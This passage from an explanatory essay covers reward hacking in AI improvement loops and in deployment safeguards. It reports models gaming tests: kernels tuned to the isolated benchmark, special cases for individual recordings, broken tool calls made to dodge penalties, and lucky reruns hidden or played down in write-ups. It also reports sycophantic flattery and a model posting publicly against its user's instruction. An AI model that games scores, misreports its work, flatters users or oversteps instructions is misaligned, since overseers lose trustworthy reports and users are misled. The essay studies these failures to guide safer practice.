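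They also worked out what simple noise would do. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain:

true gain = proxy gain × var(true) ÷ (var(true) + var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real however long the search runs, so true quality never falls. It would fall only if the error followed a different pattern, for example if it were larger for unusual answers or if the optimiser could induce it.

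Later papers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline, and argues that an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee any one of them. The papers can both be right if the survey's claim applies only to proxies that meet certain conditions. The noise formula supports the more cautious reading, since it describes an imperfect proxy that never does harm.

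*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model to exploit.

The main advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimise but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. If a proxy comes from *M* comparisons and the search may move up to a KL divergence of *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

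√min(log *M*, *K*)

Either the data or the search sets the limit. Once *K* passes about log *M*, further search adds no true gain and may reduce it. Experiments with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons showed the predicted growth with √log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain log *M* fit almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%.

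Because of the logarithm, extra data brings only small gains, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%. The amount of search that the data can support grows faster when counted in candidate answers. By the paper's bounds, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly three to ten times as many answers.

These experiments tell us less about omitted things because the comparisons came from the same model that defined true quality, so more of them always brought the proxy closer to the truth. If the people comparing two support conversations can't see that an answer was false, 300,000 comparisons will train the proxy to ignore false answers more reliably.

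### Cheating that fell without a score

The best evidence against the pessimistic conclusion comes from AIDE², the loop that rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the version with the highest hidden grade. Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions of the agent on a kind of task that the loop had not used for selection. The agents had to write faster kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The team then put the kernels into real training programs.

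A kernel counted as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that speed-up in real training or crashed. The hack rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final version. It was also 39% for the engineers' own agent. The rate fell even though the loop was optimising something else and nothing in it measured hacking.

The result is evidence that decline isn't inevitable, but it comes from a small test. The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations. Many of the combinations share a training program, which makes the evidence weaker than it would be with independent cases. The definition also doesn't account for intent. A kernel that crashes in training may be the result of poor engineering rather than cheating, and selecting for better engineering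 would produce fewer such kernels.

Two features of AIDE² may also have helped. Its hidden grade penalised solutions that did well only on the visible score, which is close to indirectly scoring what the visible score omitted. The final version also adds an instruction to every request for code, telling the model that private data will decide its score and to prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the improvement, so nobody can be sure that another loop would produce the same result.

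One of the rewrites is odder because its final version included a patch that stopped a task's scoring script from crashing on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues rightly point out that the loop repaired a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it, but the patch also means that a candidate could change its own scoring.

### Correlation, extra metrics and stopping early

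AIDE² illustrates a more general objection, that desirable qualities tend to improve together. A support agent that understands the product will resolve more tickets, fix more problems and annoy fewer people. This is often true, which is why loops that optimise imperfect scores still produce useful systems. But it can stop being true, as in the recommendation example, where revenue and total value rise together only until the system runs short of resources.

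A developer can't establish that a metric is safe to optimise by checking beforehand that it correlates with the real goal. Across a hundred support agents written by people, resolved tickets and fixed problems may correlate almost perfectly, because none of those people thought of closing tickets after one message. An automated search tries agents outside that sample, where the correlation may not hold.

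Adding the missing measure often works. Including the bedroom made the cleaning robot's proxy safe against every fixed choice of rooms, and counting customers who come back with the same problem within a month would expose early closing. But each new measure is also a proxy. If the company adds a satisfaction survey, the agent can learn to send it only after easy conversations.

Correcting for a known bias can fail to stop over-optimisation. Models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers, so the 2024 study of direct training methods added a correction for length. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse.

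Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values while the optimiser improves the rest, which is what a regression suite is meant to do. They concede that this is hard when there are many attributes and some are unknown. The other is to let a person revise the proxy as the world changes, so that it includes the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most value. In the recommendation example, the proxy would include revenue and engagement until the table reaches 10.0, and diversity and well-being after that.

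The guarantee behind this rule holds only for small steps, and only if the optimiser wastes nothing, so that whatever it takes from one attribute goes to another. Without the second condition, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only strategy with no risk of loss is to switch the optimiser off at once. Combining the two remedies works better in theory. If everything outside the proxy stays fixed, and the person always includes the most and the least rewarding attributes in the proxy, the process ends at the best possible state.

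For a support agent, the company can keep one measure out of the loop. Someone could ring 50 customers a week whose tickets the agent closed and ask whether the problem was solved. Because this number isn't used to select candidates, the search doesn't reward them for inflating it. The measure is noisy and slow, but it doesn't have to rank candidates, only show whether fixed problems and resolved tickets are still moving in the same direction. If they aren't, the company can change the score before the next run.

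Stopping early is the other common suggestion, and Gao's curves seem to support it. In Gao's reinforcement-learning experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model improved true quality no more than stopping sooner would have. But the developer can't tell from the proxy score when true quality has peaked. As with a model judge, they have to check the proxy's scores against a small independent sample.

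Some training runs have no safe early period. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that got worse almost from the start of training. The table shows three early checkpoints from a run of 476 steps.

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Each accuracy figure is rough because it comes from only 84 cases, but the final result is not in doubt. On 320 held-out cases, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and corrected only 4 that it had got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal phrasing. A rule to stop training before the model had moved far would not have helped, because the model had hardly moved when its accuracy began to fall.

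### Prime Intellect's case for training dynamics

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that a fault in the score, the explanation assumed so far, only partly accounts for reward hacking. The company, which provides tools for training models, found that the same flaw in a reward can produce fast or slow hacking, depending on what else the model has to learn.

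The experiments used a language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The model had to write short texts that obeyed rules such as "use exactly five sentences" and "do not use any commas". A program checked the rules and gave a visible reward. The training reward also included a bonus, never mentioned to the model, for using the word "silver":

reward = (1 − *w*) × visible reward + *w* × bonus

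The team kept the bonus the same, varied how hard the visible reward was to earn, and counted the training steps until half the texts contained the word.

| Visible task | What happened to the visible reward | Steps until half the texts said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule or get nothing | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
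| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking was slowest when the model could still make steady progress on the real task. When that task was too easy or too hard, only the bonus distinguished one text from another, so training pushed towards it. Forbidding the letter "v", which rules out "silver", looked like a sensible fix but made the visible task harder and encouraged the hack.

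Rare tricks spread more slowly, but the model still learned them. In a separate test with stories about an ancient forest, the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the stories before training. After 100 training steps that rewarded the word, it appeared in 47.7%, and the share was still rising.

The company presents its view as complementary to the usual one, and the results support this. Every setting in the table reached the halfway point within 100 steps. Better dynamics delayed this but did not remove the flaw in the reward. The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough that repeated runs might reorder them. A planted keyword is also a much simpler trick than most real ones.

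The idea also applies to improvement loops, even those that never train a model. Early in a run there are plenty of genuine improvements, and an exploit has to outscore them. Later, genuine improvements become rare, and a larger share of the changes that still raise the score is likely to be luck or cheating. In the first Quran experiment, Codex began adding special cases for individual recordings only after its general method had stopped improving much. It therefore makes sense to check the last few accepted changes most carefully, and to give the loop harder tasks or stop it once real progress has slowed.

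### Work that resists scoring

A support agent's score is incomplete but usable. For some work, most clearly research, it is difficult to write any score that captures what people mainly want. A program can check whether a new training method raises a benchmark result, but it can't easily determine whether the idea is new, whether the method caused the gain, or whether the question was worth asking.

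Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in October 2026 with an evaluation called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that the evaluation gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The models had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline, each with 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch then compared their gains with those of the human researchers' method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

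GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and at equal running time the part that counted achieved only 15%. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

When progress stalled, both models reran almost identical experiments and took advantage of the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups described the models' techniques at length as if they were new and effective.

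The models had a clear numerical target and raised the reported numbers, so an improvement loop with that target would have kept the changes. Only people who read the experiment records could tell that the gain was partly luck, partly slower training and partly someone else's idea. A better evaluator could have exposed the lucky checkpoints with fresh test runs and removed the advantage of slow training with a fixed time limit. Judging novelty and the honesty of the write-up was much harder to automate.

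InnovationEval covers a single invention, so it doesn't measure how well models do at research in general. Newer models have since scored higher, although they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial version of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Owen and Bye stress how fast models are improving on this task, so the 15% reflects only what models could do when they were tested.

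*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result from a second test. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. A related essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, lists creativity and judgement among the things they lacked and leaves open how soon better training might supply them.

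Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. One plausible explanation, based on the argument about omitted things, is that loops and training runs can provide endless practice on work that a program can score, but much less on work that it can't. That would widen the gap even if no open-ended work were beyond the models' abilities. None of these tests was designed to check this explanation.

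Expert grading, as in the study with unpublished papers, comes closer to measuring what people want from research, but at six days per candidate it is far too slow to guide a loop. Training a model to imitate the experts brings back the problem of scarce data. In Gao's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Current models may need fewer, but 2,000 careful comparisons of research projects would take an enormous amount of expert time.

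For work of this kind, a loop can take over the parts that have a dependable score. It can make experiments run faster, fix crashes and tune settings, while people choose the questions and interpret the results. To automate more, a team can let the loop propose research ideas and have a person decide which to accept. This is slower, and a tired reviewer can also be fooled, but a reviewer can notice when the score omits something important, which can't be detected from the score alone.

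## Moving an accepted change onto a live system

A change can pass every offline test and still do harm once people start using it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after its offline evaluations looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

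Other faults appear only under conditions that test cases rarely reproduce. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the program to keep discarding it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test conversation without a long break would never trigger the bug, and finding the cause took over a week.

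A larger test set would only partly help predict how a change will behave on a live system, because users react to what the system does and the services it calls can change without notice. Teams therefore usually release a change in stages.

### From no users to all of them

| Stage | Who gets the new version | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Broken formats, extra refusals and changed answers on real requests | How people respond |
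| Small share | Often 5% to 10% of traffic | Complaints, abandoned tasks and trouble with connected systems | Rare or slow harms |
| Wider release | Everyone, in steps | Rarer harms and the effects of full load | Harms that nobody reports or measures |

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of each live request, but users see only the old version's reply. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends this stage for catching obvious faults before they reach users. If the new version is an agent, its tools must be read-only or return recorded responses, because otherwise both versions could act on the same request and, for example, refund a customer twice.

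OpenAI similarly takes the start of a real past conversation and has the new model write the next reply. One study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. But the user's next recorded message was a response to the old model, so a replay can't show how that user would have responded to the new one.

Only the second stage gives evidence about that. Engineers call this stage a canary release, which is unrelated to canary cases. Ordinary software is healthy if requests succeed quickly, but this doesn't hold for language models, according to another post on tianpan.co (2026). A flattering reply arrives on time and without an error, so the team has to watch measures of behaviour too. An agent should also finish each task with the version that started it, so that the result can be attributed to one version.

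Problems can take a long time to detect when a new version gets a small share of traffic. Suppose a service handles 20,000 conversations a day and the new version gets 1,000 of them. If complaints rise from 2% to 3%, the team has an 80% chance of detecting the rise after about two days, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 2.2% with the same reliability takes about five weeks. A serious failure that affects one conversation in 5,000 has an 18% chance of appearing on the first day and a 75% chance of appearing within a week.

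An improvement loop can easily accept changes faster than that. Releasing them in weekly batches gives each batch more time and tests the changes together, but when a batch does badly, someone has to work out which change caused it. Anthropic had this difficulty in spring 2026, when three changes reached different groups of Claude Code users at different times. Together they looked like a vague general decline, which was hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

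### Rollback and its limits

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* says that a rollback should take under five minutes and that teams should practise it every quarter. Either a person or an automatic alarm can start a rollback. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* suggests initially basing the alarm threshold on the current version's performance, then tightening it as the agent builds a good record. One confirmed leak of private data or forbidden payment should be enough to trigger a rollback.

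A rollback should return the system to a version the team has marked as good. AWS warns that the previous version may be only an hour old, which is especially likely when an automated loop is making the changes. If the harmful change was made three versions ago, going back one version leaves it in place.

Rolling back a prompt can realistically take five minutes, but rolling back a large model can take much longer. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy on a Sunday night by editing the system prompt, then started a full rollback of the model on Monday that took about 24 hours.

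A rollback restores the software, but it can't recall an email, undo a decision a user made on bad advice, or make people forget what they read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model in internal use published a result on a public website, although its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. Actions like these need safeguards that apply before they take effect. For example, a new version can draft emails for a person to send, hold payments for an hour, or mark files for deletion without deleting them.

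Askarbekuly and colleagues took a modest version of these precautions with the verse-detection program from the Quran experiments, which an unattended loop had written in under an hour. They put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns it on or off without a new release. If the program fails, the application automatically falls back to the old hand-built one, and a regression test checks later changes. This setup suits a program that only identifies verses and has a working predecessor. But the fallback responds only to failures that software can detect, so a confident wrong answer would still reach the user.

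### Live results as the new target

Some loops skip these stages and let an agent change itself while serving users. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against this, because live feedback is noisy and one bad update can reach every user at once. It recommends collecting feedback from live use, testing possible changes offline and releasing the best one gradually. It also recommends alarms on the feedback system, since a collector that has silently stopped working can be mistaken for a period with little feedback.

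Cursor, which makes a code editor, works much faster than this. It trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for significant regressions (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

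Feedback from live use is a poor training target when the model can easily avoid a bad score. Cursor's training at first ignored any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those failures weren't penalized. Cursor then began counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward.

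Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This argument is plausible for code, where users soon find out whether it runs, but much weaker for advice. OpenAI's sycophantic update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The users in the trial liked the model, so measuring their preferences more accurately would not have exposed the harm.

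Adding live failures to the regression suite is safer. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures and found that improving on them made the model safer in use. A person should confirm what the right behaviour was before a failure becomes a test. At least one live measure, like the weekly phone calls to support customers, should stay out of both training and selection.

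### Where a person approves

In Google's tool, Melnyk and Dai have a developer approve the test plan before anything runs and later approve the proposed fix. The first approval may be the better use of the developer's limited time, because one decision about what to measure affects every candidate.

*Self-Evolving Agents*, an OpenAI guide (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), demonstrates a loop that replaces prompts automatically but advises having a person approve new prompts in real use. In the guide's example, the loop starts with a short prompt for summarizing technical documents about a drug and ends with one that includes the instruction "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires every detail of the original. Anyone who read the final prompt before approving it would see that it no longer asks for a summary.

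This didn't show in the scores because a prompt passed if three of four graders passed it, even if it completely failed the one that checked for a length of about 100 words. On the first document section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed, while a rewrite that averaged 0.762 passed. The loop also chose its winner by total score instead of average, which favours whichever prompt ran most often. The winning prompt averaged 0.802 over three sections. These sections were different, so the averages don't show which prompt was better, but they give no sign of improvement.

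When changes outnumber reviewers, reviewers should leave small gains to repeated tests, which confirm them better than people can by eye. Reviewers can check whether an edit does what its description says and whether it touches permissions, payments or safety instructions. They can also read the live requests on which the old and new versions gave different answers. If one in ten of the changed answers is harmful, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one harmful answer. If only one in 50 is harmful, the chance falls to 45%, so rare harms need tests designed to find them.

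Agents' explanations for giving up are worth reading too. In the Quran experiments, both agents independently refused to fit the same recording because its label looked wrong, and Askarbekuly and colleagues later confirmed the error.

Approval is useful only if the reviewer can block a release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the metrics were good. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when user trials look positive.

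### A robot loop that ran for 123 rounds

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an improvement loop whose tests were slower and harder to repeat than most software tests. Coding agents tried to improve the software of a robot that had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about 15 steps. Each round took one to three hours and usually included only four attempts. People could repair the testing system but could not write robot skills. Every trial took place in a simulated kitchen, so the software never ran on a real robot.

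The loop accepted 57 changes, and the robot failed at the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts. On an easier task, putting an item in a sink, it succeeded in 14 of 230, mostly when it happened to drop the item in the right place.

The evaluator was a model of the physical world, and parts of it were wrong. It counted any object within 0.85 metres of the arm's base as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot almost exactly at that distance, where it couldn't grasp the object. The description of the robot's controls also left out the lift that raises its body, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf.

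The acceptance tests made opposite kinds of mistake:

| Problem | What happened |
|---|---|
| Too coarse | A fix had to work on 60% of the recorded failures, but there were often only two, so a fix that worked on one of them failed |
| Too permissive | 22 changes passed although they had won none of their comparisons with the old version |
| Too noisy | 16 of 36 differences between old and new versions did not recur in a repeat |
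| Blind to later steps | In one round, five of six tests of a new grasp ended before the robot tried to grasp anything |

The last problem also limits what a real improvement can achieve. For a task made of consecutive steps, Wang gives the gain in overall success as

chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of finishing afterwards

In the later rounds, only 2.7% of fridge attempts passed the first four steps. Suppose a change makes the fifth step succeed 30 percentage points more often, and each of the ten remaining steps succeeds half the time. The overall success rate then rises by about eight in a million, too little to detect in any practical number of trials. Wang suggests starting some tests partway through the task, so that later steps get enough trials, but hasn't tested this.

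Wang concludes that the agents were rarely the bottleneck. People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every accepted change, and several of these began when an agent explained why it wouldn't attempt a fix. The models and tests kept changing during this single run, so it can't show how much each problem mattered. Wang also cites ENPIRE, a system in which agents reached near-perfect success on delicate tasks with real robots, helped by automatic resetting and checking. The fridge result is therefore poor evidence that robot loops can't work, though it does give good reason not to count accepted changes as progress.

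### When to stop the loop

Every loop needs a fixed budget, but most should stop before they exhaust it. Kwatra and colleagues stop when the score passes a target or the loop reaches its retry limit, and engineers get an alert if it reaches the limit. The Quran loop stopped after about 15 experiments without progress. That rule is sensible where improvements are frequent, but it stops too early where they are rare. In the training-recipe experiments by Ning and colleagues, 45 of 1,197 trials produced an improvement. If improvements arrived at random at that rate, a stretch of 15 trials would have a 56% chance of containing none. The stretch would have to be about 78 trials long for that chance to fall below 5%.

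A limit on failed experiments wouldn't have helped much in the robot study, because changes kept passing. A rule based on the final task could have stopped the loop too early, since by round 16 the agents had taught the robot to look around for objects it couldn't see. Counting the steps the robot completes would have registered smaller advances like this one and exposed the later standstill, when the fridge and cabinet attempts ended the same way for 13 rounds in a row.

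Some events should stop a loop at once, however well it is scoring:

- a score that is impossible, or a pass on a canary case;
- a serious sandbox alert, or a failure of the monitoring;
- a rollback on the live system whose cause nobody has found;
- a rising score while an independent measure falls.

A queue of unreviewed changes is also a good reason to pause, because the loop would otherwise keep building on work that a reviewer may reject. Before restarting, the team should change whatever caused the stop. The robot loop used the same four starting scenes for each task throughout, and its agents were still proposing fixes for failures they had seen more than twenty times.
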